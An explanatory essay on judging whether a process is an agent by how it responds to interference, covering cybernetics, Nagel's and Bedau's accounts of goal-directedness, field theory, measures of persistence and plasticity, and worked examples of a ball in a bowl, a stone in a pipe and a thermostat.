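# Judging whether a process is an agent by how it responds to interference

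## What it means to test a process for agency by interfering with it

In philosophy, an agent is a being that can act, and agency is the exercise of that capacity. Adult humans are agents and stones are not, but philosophers and biologists disagree about many cases in between, such as wasps, bacteria and thermostats. One way to sort these cases is to interfere with the thing and watch how it responds. An experimenter can push it, block its path, move whatever it is heading for, or change the effects of its movements. For example, a dog and a rolling ball may cross a lawn along the same line, so their paths alone tell an onlooker little about whether either is an agent. If someone puts a fence in the way, the ball stops, while the dog looks for a gap.

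Interference here means any change made from outside to a process, its inputs or its surroundings. The process's output is anything it does that an observer can record, such as a movement, a switch setting or a text.

### Three versions of the test

An observer who interferes with a process could look for any of three responses. The choice matters because a process can show one without showing another.

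- Mere change is the weakest version of the test: the output differs after the interference, whatever the reason. Push a door and it swings.
- Compensation is the middle version: the output changes in a way that offsets the interference and preserves some result. Scoop water out of a toilet cistern and the float drops, the valve opens, and the tank fills to its old level.
- Adaptation to consequences is the strongest version: the process changes how it acts because its actions now lead to different results. Swap the wires behind two light switches and before long the people in the house press the other one.

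Compensation and adaptation to consequences both change a system's output and preserve a result, but only adaptation changes the policy, the rule that links what the system observes to what it does. The cistern's policy is to open the valve when the water is low and shut it when the water is high. Scooping out water changes the cistern's output but not its policy. If someone fits a pump that draws water out of the tank whenever the valve is open, low water still opens the valve, the level falls further, and the valve stays open over an empty tank. The people with the swapped wires do better because they change their policy.

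Someone might think about the wiring, or might press switches at random until the hall lights up and then keep the new habit. Adaptation can therefore come from deliberation, which means comparing possible actions by their expected results before acting, or from trial and error.

Changing in response to interference doesn't show that a process is an agent, because anything with causes would pass that test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a very broad sense in which agency is "virtually everywhere", because things act on each other whenever they enter into causal relations. Some philosophers take that sense seriously. *On Action and Integration* (2025) discusses the philosopher John Hyman's view that an action is the causing of a change by a substance, meaning a thing as opposed to an event. But Hyman distinguishes human action by a further condition, that it must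 result from the integrated working of a person's cognitive and motor systems.

A test of agency is worthless if ordinary machines or inert objects pass it. This triviality objection defeats any test that requires only that a process change when interfered with. It also has some force against tests that require the process to compensate for the interference, since a cistern does this when it refills after losing water. The serious debate is about whether tests based on compensation or on adaptation to consequences can withstand the objection.

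### Plasticity, persistence and what would happen

The facts a test reveals about a process hold whether or not anyone carries out the test. A cistern in an empty house, untouched for a month, would still refill if someone scooped out water. A process can also appear to compensate for a disturbance when it does not. If one gust knocks a drifting balloon off its line and a second happens to knock it back, the balloon seems to have corrected its course, but nothing in it would have brought it back without the second gust.

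Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, gives another reason to look beyond what actually happens. A system can have a goal it never reaches, as when a machine chases its target but overshoots every time and never recovers. Having a goal therefore can't consist in a record of reaching it. The obvious alternative is to explain goals by what the system would do if certain disturbances occurred, but simple claims of this kind have counterexamples, such as a cat waiting at an empty mousehole.

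The two main properties in this literature are plasticity and persistence. A system has plasticity with respect to a result if it reaches that result from different starting points or by different routes. It has persistence if it compensates when something disturbs it on the way. Tugby defines a disturbance as whatever would prevent the result if the system didn't compensate. In his example, a falcon released anywhere in a field makes its way to nearby prey, which is plasticity. If the prey runs or an obstacle appears, the falcon adjusts its flight, which is persistence. The general idea is that "the end-state is more constant than the method of reaching it," as the biologist E. S. Russell put it in a passage that appears in The Nature Institute's *Goal-Directed Activity in Life*.

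Persistence always has limits. Tugby's definition covers disturbances "within a certain range", and a falcon with a broken wing can't catch prey. So a single failure to compensate is weak evidence against agency, unless the experimenter has some idea of the range.

Failures can also be informative. A dung beetle that has collected its ball of dung heads away from the pile, where other beetles might steal it, and keeps its course over stones and through grass. *Agency as Internal Control* (Babcock and McShea, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers fitted beetles with head shields that hid the sky. Those beetles could not find their way away from the pile. Their legs and nervous systems were intact, but they could no longer see the polarised light by which they steer. Watching undisturbed beetles would not have established that they depend on this light.

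Plasticity and persistence are patterns in behaviour that negative feedback can produce. In negative feedback, a measured error drives a change that reduces the error. In the cistern, the error is the gap between the water level and the level at which the float shuts the valve.

### The attempt to explain purpose without minds

The idea that feedback could explain purpose came out of wartime engineering. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces it to an anti-aircraft predictor that the mathematician Norbert Wiener and his colleague Julian Bigelow tried to build to forecast where an aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as shrinking the gap between a current state and an intended one. Wiener and Bigelow then wrote a seven-page essay with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth that helped to found cybernetics,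 the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed studying any object, living or not, through its output and the relation of that output to its input. They defined input as any outside event that modifies the object, and output as any change the object produces in its surroundings. They deliberately left out what is inside the object. They called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", where the goal is a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event.

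"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) defines purposeful behavior as behavior that "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal." It concedes that "may be interpreted" is vague and uses examples to clarify it. A clock has a purpose for its owner, but its movement does not tend toward any final condition. A gun can also serve a purpose, but it can be fired at random, so reaching a goal is not part of how the gun itself works. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism, however, is built to pursue a target.

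They then defined teleological behaviour more narrowly, as behaviour controlled by the error, meaning the difference between the object's current state and its goal. They thought teleology had a bad name chiefly because people had defined it as a cause that comes later than its effect. Their definition avoids this problem, since the present error, not the future impact, turns a torpedo's rudder.

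Two of their examples bear on how to run a test. When a frog strikes at a fly, the movement is probably too fast for nerve signals from the eye to alter it. An experimenter who moved the fly before the strike would see the frog adjust its aim, but one who moved it a moment later would see a miss, so the result of the test depends on when the experimenter interferes. In the other example, feedback goes wrong. A machine that follows a moving light may overshoot, overcorrect, and swing more and more widely until it misses altogether. Rosenblueth and his colleagues compared this with patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to the mouth, spilling the water. In both cases the error plainly guides the movement, even though the movement fails to reach its goal.

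Over the next two decades Sommerhoff (1950), Braithwaite (1953) and Nagel (1961) developed related accounts. These differed in detail, but as Tugby presents them, they all aimed to explain what a falcon and a heat-seeking missile have in common without using words like "goal" or "intention". The designer's wishes therefore could not settle whether a system was goal-directed. A system that came together by accident might be goal-directed, and a weapon might be organised to pursue victims its designer never intended.

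Okasha (2022) recounts in *Goal Attributions in Biology* how Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, later compared this approach with two rivals. One rival tied goals to the intentions of a mind, which made no sense for a tadpole turning into a frog. The other tied them to an inner programme, such as a set of genetic instructions, which nobody can determine from the behaviour. Nagel preferred to treat goal-directedness as a property that a system has because of how its parts are organised. His standard example was the human body's regulation of the water content of blood, which stays near 90 per cent despite many kinds of disturbance. He also added a requirement on the independence of the internal parts, to exclude cases such as a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl.

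Okasha doubts that the programme identified a real kind of thing. A biologist who learns how a salamander regrows a limb learns nothing about how a salmon finds its home stream, and perhaps such cases are alike only in reminding people of someone trying to do something. If the class is real, he argues, its members must share something internal, most plausibly a state that represents the goal. This is a serious objection to defining goal-directedness by outward behaviour, but a weaker one to using interference as evidence, since an internal representation of a goal ought to make some difference to how a process responds to interference.

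### Goal-directed things that are not agents

Suppose the mid-century programme had worked completely. It would have delivered an account of goal-directedness, and many authors hold that agency takes more.

Babcock and McShea treat agents as a subset of goal-directed systems, a class so broad that they count even a rock falling down a well as minimally goal-directed. To show what agency adds, they compare two people moving away from a beach. A rip current carries one of them out, however hard that person swims against it. The other swims out on purpose, to escape the noise of children playing near the shore. Both trajectories are goal-directed on their theory, but only the second is the swimmer's own act, because the desire for quiet that directs it is part of the person.

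A record of the two paths might not show which swimmer was deliberate, but the right interference would. If the children went home, the deliberate swimmer would have no reason to continue, while the other would go on drifting. Babcock and McShea's criterion is still not behavioural, because for them agency depends on where the guidance comes from. But an experimenter can often identify that source by interfering and observing the response.

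The same gap appears in *Biological agency*, a critical paper on the idea that all organisms are agents, where agency is the capacity for activity that is both goal-directed and self-determining. The term "goal-directed" also has more than one sense. As Okasha points out, students of animal minds use it for behaviour that comes from a mental representation of a goal. An insect flying towards a light is goal-directed by the standards of Nagel's generation, but many researchers in animal psychology treat it as a standard example of behaviour that is not goal-directed.

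### The standard view in the philosophy of action

Most philosophers of action started with people who do things for reasons, rather than with how a process responds to interference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the standard conception of action to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, who explained action in general through intentional action. Suppose someone turns on a light and unintentionally alerts a burglar. Alerting the burglar still counts as something the person did, because the same event was intentional under the description "turning on the light".

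Davidson added the claim that reasons cause actions. On the resulting standard theory, an event is an intentional action if the right mental states cause it in the right way. The right states are ones that make sense of the event from the agent's point of view, namely a desire for some end and a belief about how to get it, or, in later versions, an intention. *Reasons, actions, and the will* describes how many of Davidson's contemporaries in 1963 were convinced that reasons could not be causes, and how he did more than anyone to overturn that consensus.

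Specifying what counts as "in the right way" is a well-known difficulty. Davidson imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope and intends to loosen his grip to be free of the weight and danger. The intention so unnerves him that his hand goes slack. His intention has caused the movement he intended, but he has not acted. Interference can help distinguish this case from action. If tightening the grip released the rope, a climber acting on the intention would tighten his hand, while the unnerved climber's hand would still go slack.

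On the standard theory, then, passing an interference test can be evidence of agency, but it is not what makes something an agent. A device that adapted perfectly without beliefs, desires or intentions would not be acting intentionally. How much this excludes depends on what it takes to have a belief. Davidson thought it took language, which would limit agency to humans. Others read the theory as an account of one important kind of agency, leaving room for simpler kinds. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, thinks that starting from intentional action makes it hard to give a positive account of the simpler kinds.

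Neither side has to treat deliberation as necessary for agency. People drive cars and improvise jazz without weighing options as they go, and defenders of the standard theory reply that beliefs and intentions can cause an action without conscious reasoning. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) comes closer to requiring deliberation, since it takes the essential property of an agent to be the ability to model what would result from its possible actions.

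Other philosophers make sensitivity to results central instead of mental states. Bennett, in *Cognitive ethology*, builds on Charles Taylor's work from 1964 and proposes that an animal has a certain goal if it reliably does whatever would bring that goal about, provided it physically can. For example, an animal whose goal is eating will kill when killing leads to eating. Stout (1991), in *The Teleological Explanation of Action*, goes further and describes an action as the result of a causal process that adapts its results to whatever is in fact rational to do. For Stout, explanation by beliefs and desires depends on this more basic kind of explanation. Both proposals are close to adaptation to consequences, though Bennett's generalisation could also be true of an animal with a large enough stock of fixed responses.

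Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) distinguishes three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one works from its material make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one ignores the material and assumes that the thing will work as designed, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will do whatever furthers those desires in the light of those beliefs.

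In *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), Dennett counts anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts "reliably and voluminously" as a believer in the fullest sense, "whatever its innards". We can check such predictions by interfering, for example by moving an animal's food and seeing whether the animal goes where a rational creature that wanted the food would go. But the method is very permissive. Dennett applies it to a thermostat, which turns off the boiler once it "believes" the room is warm enough, and even to lightning, which an electrician once described to him as always wanting the best way to ground and sometimes being tricked into a worse one.

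## A ball in a bowl and a stone in a pipe

A ball in a bowl does well on the compensation test, though nobody thinks it is an agent. If someone pushes it up the side and lets go, it rolls back and forth in smaller and smaller arcs and comes to rest at the bottom. It does the same after a harder push or one in another direction, as long as it stays in the bowl. So it has plasticity, because it reaches the bottom from many starting points, and persistence, because it comes back after a disturbance.

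The ball comes back because, on a slope, part of its weight pulls it downhill. This pull disappears only at the bottom, where the surface is level. Friction gradually uses up the energy from the push, so the ball settles there. Nothing in the ball measures its distance from the bottom or compares rolling down with staying put.

Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls this the equilibrium problem. Many systems that settle into a steady state are plastic and persistent, but only some of them seem to have goals. Excluding them all would be a mistake, since the body's regulation of water in the blood seems goal-directed and also settles into a steady state. But Nagel admitted that if they were all accepted, "goal-directed" would apply to nearly every process and would be superfluous. Bedau adds that a faulty system would then count as directed at the wrong result. A cistern with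 a jammed valve settles with its water at the overflow pipe, and it would be odd to conclude that overflowing has become its goal.

Bedau rejects the idea that a steady state is a goal only if people take an interest in it, because there are surely organisms that nobody will ever discover, and they still have goals. Caring about whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl also doesn't give the marble a goal.

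### Nagel's requirement on internal parts

Nagel replied that a goal-directed system needs several internal parts that respond to one another. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, describe how he contrasted the ball with a homing torpedo. When the target ship moves, its sound reaches the torpedo from a new angle. This changes the state of some of the torpedo's parts, other parts respond, and together they turn the rudder until the torpedo is heading for the ship again. A solid ball has no parts that could do this.

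He made the idea more precise by requiring that the variables governing the system be independent. He counted two variables as independent if any value of one could occur with any value of the other, at least within certain limits. His example was the Watt governor, a device whose arms spread as a steam engine speeds up, reducing the supply of steam. If someone disconnects the governor, the engine can run at any speed with the arms at any spread, because the two are tied together by the connection and not by a law of nature. In a simple pendulum, by contrast, the force that restores the bob is not independent of the force that deflects it, and the same is true of the ball.

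Bedau points out that Nagel never made it quite clear which variables have to be independent, and he considers the possibilities in turn. If any two variables that affect the system will do, then a pendulum hanging from a rubber band counts as goal-directed, because its swing depends on both gravity and the temperature, which alters the band's length. Most real pendulums would also count, since air resistance and other independent factors affect them. If there must instead be two independent forces restoring the system to its steady state, then a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath counts, because gravity and magnetism both restore it, even though adding the magnet does not give it a goal.

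Requiring the restoring parts to coordinate with each other would exclude gravity and magnetism, but it would also exclude Nagel's own standard example. The kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it, and each responds to the concentration of water in the blood, not to what the other is doing. Requiring the restoring forces to be independent of the deflecting forces is even worse, because in a system that compensates well, the restoring forces match whatever deflects it.

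Nagel's final version allowed for this. It requires the deflecting and restoring variables to be independent except for the match that the system itself brings about. Engine speed and arm spread meet this requirement because they are independent once someone disconnects the governor. Bedau replies that a ball in a bowl meets it too, because if someone smashes the bowl, the ball's displacements no longer produce any matching force.

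This argument is a little hasty, because disconnecting the governor leaves two variables that can each take any value, while smashing the bowl leaves no restoring force. A steeper bowl would be a better example for Bedau. At the same distance from the bottom, the restoring force on the ball is stronger, so the relation between displacement and force depends on how someone made the bowl, much as the relation between speed and arm spread depends on how someone built the engine.

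Still, Nagel had noticed a real difference, and an experimenter could find it by interfering inside the system. If the connection between a torpedo's sound detector and its rudder is cut, both parts still work, but the torpedo stops correcting its course. The ball has no such connection to cut. The torpedo also turns using its own power, whereas the ball rolls back on energy from the push that displaced it.

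So Nagel's requirement separates the ball from the torpedo. It is less useful as a test of agency, because it also counts the steam governor as goal-directed, and few people would call a governor an agent. Nagel could accept that result because he was explaining goal-directedness. Anyone who uses his requirement to test for agency faces the triviality objection again, because the governor passes the test.

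Nagel was also less confident about the line between goal-directed processes and others than his critics sometimes suggest. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, quotes a 1961 passage in which Nagel recalls that physicists before Newton regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed, because they thought each was heading for its natural place. Nagel left open whether the modern distinction always has an objective basis or sometimes depends on the perspective and assumptions of whoever is analysing the system.

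Bedau argues that the marble isn't goal-directed because its return to the bottom of the bowl benefits no one. He imagines a creature that keeps its balance using an organ in which a marble-like object rolls in a bowl-like cavity. The object moves exactly as a marble would in a kitchen bowl, but its movement benefits the creature, so the organ has a function and belongs to a goal-directed system. He argues that the more complicated machinery can't explain the difference, because a solar system can also contain a simple equilibrium system within a complex whole without either having a goal.

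If Bedau is right, pushing the marble cannot show whether it is part of a goal-directed system, because it responds the same way in the organ and in the kitchen. An experimenter would have to interfere with the benefit, perhaps by fixing the marble in place and seeing whether the creature falls over. The account also needs a way to tell which things can benefit. Bedau thinks that plants have interests of their own and that the vortex in a draining bathtub has none, but he grants that explaining why would take a theory of value.

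### Direction from a larger field

Daniel McShea, a biologist at Duke University, and his colleagues think that Nagel looked in the wrong place. In *Upper-directed systems* (2012), McShea argued that in all seemingly goal-directed systems, a thing moves inside a larger structure that directs it. In *An externalist teleology* (2021), Babcock and McShea call this larger structure a field. The term covers magnetic fields and chemical gradients, but also the wall of a balloon, which confines the gas inside, and the laws and customs that govern buying a pack of gum.

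They also use the torpedo as an example, but attribute its course corrections to the sound spreading out from the ship. The torpedo's electronics are necessary, but without the sound they carry no information about where the ship is. Because the sound is present wherever the torpedo strays, it can always put the torpedo back on course. Sunflowers depend on sunlight in the same way. Young plants turn from east to west during the day, but in a greenhouse with a fixed light they stop turning.

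McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, count the ball in the bowl as goal-directed because it heads for the bottom persistently and plastically under the guidance of a gravitational field. A thrown ball is different, since it doesn't return to its path after a gust of wind deflects it. They add that goal-directedness comes in degrees. The ball in the bowl has very little, because there is only one level of nesting, a solid object in a field. A dung beetle has much more, because it contains fields within fields and many such systems working side by side.

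Gravity alone can't guide the ball to that particular spot, though. It pulls downwards with practically the same force everywhere in the room, and on a level table the ball would stay wherever someone put it. The shape of the bowl determines where the ball ends up. Field theory can account for this by counting the bowl as a field too, since any structure that surrounds something smaller can be one. But then almost everything is inside some field, and the theory has to rely on its further condition that the field direct what is inside it. For the ball, the only evidence that it is being directed is the plasticity and persistence that raised the problem.

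McShea and his colleagues can attribute goals to many things because they have a separate and stricter account of agency. For Babcock and McShea, a thing is an agent to the extent that it controls itself from within. They take their notion of control from Dennett, for whom A controls B if changes in A reliably show up as changes in B. Someone who throws dice causes them to land as they do, but does not control how they land. A falling rock and the ball control no part of themselves, so they have next to no agency. A hurricane has a little, because its rotation shapes the eye and the wall of cloud around it.

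Babcock and McShea's account has the odd consequence that interference can give a creature more agency while making it worse at compensating. They conclude that a dung beetle lost under a head shield has more agency than one that can see the sky, because nothing outside it is directing its path. They embrace this result and argue that animals do best by giving up some control to their surroundings. On their account, compensation is therefore evidence of goal-directedness but a poor measure of agency.

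### Measuring goal-directedness

If goal-directedness comes in degrees, it should be measurable. Lee and McShea devised one measure for persistence and another for plasticity, and tried them on bacteria and a person.

Persistence, in their sense, is how much more often something moves towards its goal than chance would predict. Let N be the number of moves, G the number that bring the thing closer to the goal, and R the probability that a randomly moving thing would get closer on any one move. Then persistence is

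P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R).

Something that moves at random scores about 0, and something that always moves towards the goal scores 1. R corrects for the surroundings. Near the edge of a dish, for example, a bacterium that doesn't respond to the food at the centre will still often move towards it, because the edge stops it from moving further out.

To measure plasticity, Lee and McShea plot the length of the path to the goal against the starting distance and fit a straight line. Plasticity is 1 divided by the slope, so it is 1 if each extra centimetre of starting distance adds one centimetre to the path, and 0.5 if it adds two.

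For the bacteria, they used recordings of *E. coli* in a narrow channel where the concentration of an attractive chemical rose steadily from one end to the other. They noted every half second whether each bacterium had moved up or down the gradient. In one stretch of the channel, 13,748 of 26,303 moves (52.3 per cent) were in the right direction. Chance would give 50 per cent, so persistence was about 0.045. It was close to 0.04 in most of the channel. Plasticity was 0.71 for bacteria heading for one line across the channel and 0.50 for those heading for a line further up the gradient.

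The human subject had to find a heat source hidden under a metal plate, using one fingertip and moving one step at a time along a grid. Over 40 runs, persistence ranged from about 0.08 to 0.47 at distances of up to 12 steps. It was higher within about four steps of the source, roughly where the subject began to feel the heat. Further out, the subject tended to avoid the edges of the plate and search new areas, which probably raised the score. Plasticity was only 0.18 because each extra step of starting distance added more than five steps to the path.

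Lee and McShea say the set-ups were too different for a comparison, so the results don't show that bacteria are more plastic than people. The bacterial figures also include only those that reached the line while the camera was following them. Long, wandering paths were more likely to drop out, especially from distant starting points, which probably made the bacteria look more efficient than they were. The more interesting finding is that the bacteria scored low on persistence and fairly high on plasticity, while the human did the opposite. Lee and McShea take this as a sign that goal-directedness combines at least two things.

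They did not measure a ball, but their formulas are easy to apply to one. A ball released from rest on the side of a bowl rolls straight to the bottom, where a run ends in their basic model. Every move is in the right direction and the path is as short as possible, so the ball scores 1 for persistence and 1 for plasticity, both higher than the human's scores.

One could instead treat the slope as part of the surroundings, like the edge of the dish, and correct for it. Then even an object with no goal would be certain to move downhill, R would be 1, and the formula for persistence would divide zero by zero. So before calculating anything, one has to decide whether the slope is guiding the ball or merely constraining it, which was the point in dispute. Lee and McShea intend their measures for systems that people already agree are goal-directed, and they set no score above which a system counts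 as goal-directed.

### A stone that happens to fit

The ball responds to interference but isn't an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a different example, a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as any plug a plumber might have chosen, but it does so by accident and wouldn't respond to interference in any useful way.

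The stone passes the weakest version of the test, since it moves if someone pushes it hard enough, but it fails the middle version. It does not go back if someone knocks it out of the pipe, and water flows past it if someone widens the pipe. The stone is a problem mainly for accounts of agency based on how good a result is, regardless of how it came about.

Kenton and colleagues compare their account of agents with several earlier ones. One is Alex Flint's 2020 proposal that something is an optimising system if it reliably heads for one of a few target states. This definition seems to exclude a stone already stuck in a pipe, because the stone isn't moving towards anything, but the ball in the bowl fits it very well.

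Flint was defining optimising systems, which can include much more than an agent. When a person builds a house, the system includes the bricks and the site as well as the person. Kenton and colleagues object that the definition leaves open which part is the agent and which is its environment. Flint also proposed redirectability, which roughly means that the system could be changed to head for a different target. Kenton and colleagues doubt that this picks out the agent, because changing almost any part of a system changes where it is likely to end up. Tilting the bowl, for example, sends the ball to a different resting place, but that doesn't make the bowl an agent.

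Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed in 2018 that an agent is a system whose behaviour we can describe more briefly by mentioning a goal. Suppose an observer records every turn a woman makes while crossing a city. The list is long, but "she is taking the shortest route to the station" conveys nearly all of it to anyone with a map.

Kenton and colleagues raise two objections. First, when a system has very few possible behaviours, such as a single choice between left and right, the plain description is already so short that mentioning a goal can't shorten it. Second, because the proposal considers only what a system actually does, it may treat things that do the best thing by accident, such as the stone, as agents.

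The second objection may not work for a single stone. "It stays where it is" is at least as brief as "it blocks the pipe as well as possible", so mentioning a goal doesn't shorten the description. The objection is stronger with a thousand pipes of different widths, each blocked by a stone that happens to fit. "Each stone fits its pipe" is far shorter than a list of a thousand sizes, even though every fit is by hypothesis an accident. Anyone who came across a thousand such pipes would suspect that somebody had chosen the stones. The short description would be good evidence of an agent, but the agent would be whoever chose the stones.

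Kenton and colleagues themselves reply that the stone would not change size if the pipe were wider. They compare it with a firm that sets its price to maximise profit, which would probably charge a different price if it knew that customers cared more about price. On their account, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. This is the strongest version of the test. The stone is not an agent because it would stay the same whatever effect blocking the pipe had.

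One has to choose the interference carefully, though. Suppose a stream carries stones of many sizes into a pipe. Small stones wash through until a larger one gets stuck. If the pipe were wider, an even larger stone would get stuck, so the stone's size depends on the pipe's width, although nothing in the stream is trying to block the pipe. A better experiment would leave the width alone and change the consequences of blocking the pipe, for example by adding a second pipe that carries the water around the blockage. Stones of the same size would still get stuck, even though they no longer stopped the water, whereas a plumber who wanted to stop the water would also block the second pipe.

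The ball fails this kind of test as well. If reaching the bottom of the bowl set off a spring that threw the ball out, the ball would still roll down the next time. A simple torpedo with a fixed rule for turning sound into rudder movements also fails. If someone reverses the connections to its rudder, it will turn away from the ship whenever it should turn towards it, however often it misses.

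## The thermostat

A simple thermostat is a temperature-controlled switch. It turns the heating on when the room is a degree colder than the set point, the temperature chosen on the dial, and off when the room is a degree warmer. In between, it leaves the heating as it is. It meets the requirement that Nagel used to exclude the ball in the bowl, because the sensor and the heater would each still work if someone cut the wire between them. Yet hardly anyone thinks a thermostat is an agent, so it has become the standard example for people who think a test of agency is too easy to pass.

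### One room, two interferences

Suppose a room loses 100 watts of heat for every degree it is warmer than the air outside. It is 5°C outside and the thermostat is set to 20°C. At 20°C the room is 15 degrees warmer than outside, so it loses 1,500 watts. The heater gives 3,000 watts, so it needs to run half the time.

When someone opens a window, the loss rises to 150 watts per degree, so keeping the room at 20°C takes 2,250 watts instead of 1,500. The room cools faster when the heater is off and warms more slowly when it is on, so the heater runs three quarters of the time and the room stays at about 20°C. The thermostat compensates through negative feedback, although nothing in it detects windows. At 200 watts per degree the heater would have to run all the time, and if the room lost heat any faster it would settle below 20°C.

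A timer that ran the heater for half of every hour would also keep the closed room at an average of 20°C. But if someone opened the window, the timer would still supply 1,500 watts. That would keep the room only 10 degrees warmer than the outside air, so the temperature would fall to 15°C. An observer who read only the thermometer could easily mistake the timer for the thermostat until someone opened the window.

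Next, someone shuts the window and replaces the heater with a cooler of equal power, connected to the same switch. When the room drops a degree below the set point, the thermostat closes the switch, as before. This makes the room colder, so the switch stays closed. The temperature stops falling only when heat leaks in from outside as fast as the cooler removes it. At 100 watts per degree, that requires the room to be 30 degrees colder than outside, so the room cools towards −25°C.

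With no thermostat and no cooler, the room would have settled at 5°C. Even the timer would have done less damage, because it would have run the cooler half the time, removing 1,500 watts on average and bringing the room down to −10°C.

| Device | Heater, window shut | Heater, window open | Cooler, window shut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 20°C | 20°C | −25°C |
| Timer | 20°C | 15°C | −10°C |

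Feedback makes the thermostat better than the timer when the window is open, but worse when the switch controls a cooler, because every fall in temperature keeps the cooler running. In real houses, many heat pumps can either heat or cool, depending on the position of a valve. If an installer configures the thermostat for the wrong position, the house gets colder when it should get warmer. The people who live there soon notice and call the installer back. The thermostat compensates but does not adapt to consequences, so it keeps closing the switch when the room is cold and opening it when the room is warm.

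A thermostat responds to the results of its own actions, because the heater warms the sensor, which then opens the switch. An online essay, *Feedback is central to agency*, describes agents as devices "whose behavior depends on the consequences of their own behavior" and counts thermostats as simple adaptive systems. That is right in one sense, but the results of closing the switch affect only how long it stays closed, not the rule for closing it. With the cooler connected, the sensor still registers the falling temperature, and the rule keeps the cooler running.

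### The objection as an argument

The triviality objection to the compensation test goes as follows.

1. If a test of agency is sound, everything that passes it is an agent.
2. A thermostat passes the compensation test.
3. A thermostat is not an agent.
4. Therefore, the compensation test is not sound.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the open window shows that the thermostat passes the test. People who deny that a thermostat is an agent usually have little reason beyond the feeling that calling it one would be absurd.

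Compensating for disturbances is not enough to make a process an agent, but every agent may do it to some extent. If so, a process that never compensates for anything is not an agent, and the test is still useful for ruling things out.

An ordinary thermostat doesn't pass the test of adaptation to consequences, so a critic who wants to use the same argument against that test needs a machine that does.

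### Accepting the thermostat as a minimal agent

Some authors are willing to count a thermostat as an agent. In the best-known example, *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) credits a simple thermostat with three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He was writing about beliefs and goals, not agency as such, but on the standard theory of action these are the ingredients of agency.

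The philosopher John Searle once asked McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had, and McCarthy named these three. Searle later told the story as his favourite example of exaggerated claims for computers, in a passage that Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints.

McCarthy's position is more careful than the anecdote suggests. He considers it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when this conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. He grants that nobody needs to talk about beliefs to understand a thermostat, and says he defends ascribing beliefs to one "partly as a provocation".

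He also limits what one may ascribe, so he can ascribe beliefs to a thermostat without ascribing them to everything. He ascribes to the thermostat no opinion about whether the heating is on or who won the battle of Waterloo, and he sees no need to say that it understands the concept "too cold". He generally prefers to explain a thing's behaviour with as few beliefs as possible, so he ascribes none to a stone that never changes or does anything.

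One of McCarthy's examples is his own house, where thermostats upstairs and downstairs controlled the flow of hot water. When it became too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed the rooms were cold or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was. In fact, a controller had tried to shut off the water, but a valve was stuck. The household turned the whole system off until the house cooled, then let both floors warm up together. He notes that the heating system was physically able to do the same but lacked the knowledge. A more advanced system would know whether its attempts had succeeded and adapt when they failed.

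Much like the cooler, the stuck valve changed the effects of the controller's output, and only the people in the house adapted. Someone can therefore count a thermostat as a minimal agent and still use the strongest version of the test to distinguish it from those people.

Dennett also accepts the thermostat as an extreme case of a system that people can predict from the intentional stance. He is prepared to give it about half a dozen beliefs, including the belief, which McCarthy leaves out, that turning on the boiler is the way to make the room warmer. But he doubts that these states are really about rooms or boilers. With a different sensor and output, the same mechanism could control the amount of water in a tank or the speed of a train. Its states mean only that something is too high or too low and that a certain response is due.

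Dennett then imagines a better thermostat. It can see people shivering, understand them when they say how cold they are, and work out that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses the fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the draught-proofing. Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything except heating rooms. Eventually it could do no other job without being redesigned, and at that point, he argues, its states are about heat and about the particular room it is in. He thinks there is "no magic moment" at which a simple control device turns into something that really represents the world.

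A richer thermostat of this kind would also have a better chance with the cooler, because it could see that people shivered more the longer it kept the switch closed. Dennett expects such a system to respond to a changed environment by moving into a new state that suits it. So as a thermostat becomes richer in his sense, it should be able to adapt to more kinds of changed consequences.

Dennett raises a version of the triviality objection himself. A lectern behaves exactly like a rational agent that wants to be at the centre of the civilised world and believes it is already there. He excludes the lectern because the intentional stance gives no new predictions about it. We already knew it would stay put, and made up the beliefs and desires to fit.

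The same reply applies to the thermostat, because an engineer can predict its behavior from its design. Dennett answers that the stance's success is an objective fact about a system, even if some observers can do without it. But the stance fails when the cooler is connected. A rational agent that wanted the room at 20°C would not keep a switch closed for hours while the room froze. Someone could make the stance predict this by adding that the thermostat will always believe that closing the switch warms the room, whatever happens. But only someone who already knew how thermostats work would think to add this, so the belief is no more useful for prediction than the lectern's.

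Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993) gives a reason not to attribute beliefs and wants to a thermostat. Under his "unity condition", such attributions are justified only if they bring together episodes that otherwise have little in common. An animal looks for food in many ways, prompted by many different sights and smells. No single stimulus or movement occurs in every case, but in each one the animal does something likely to get it food. A thermostat has one kind of input and one kind of output, so "it closes the switch when the room is cold" already covers everything it does.

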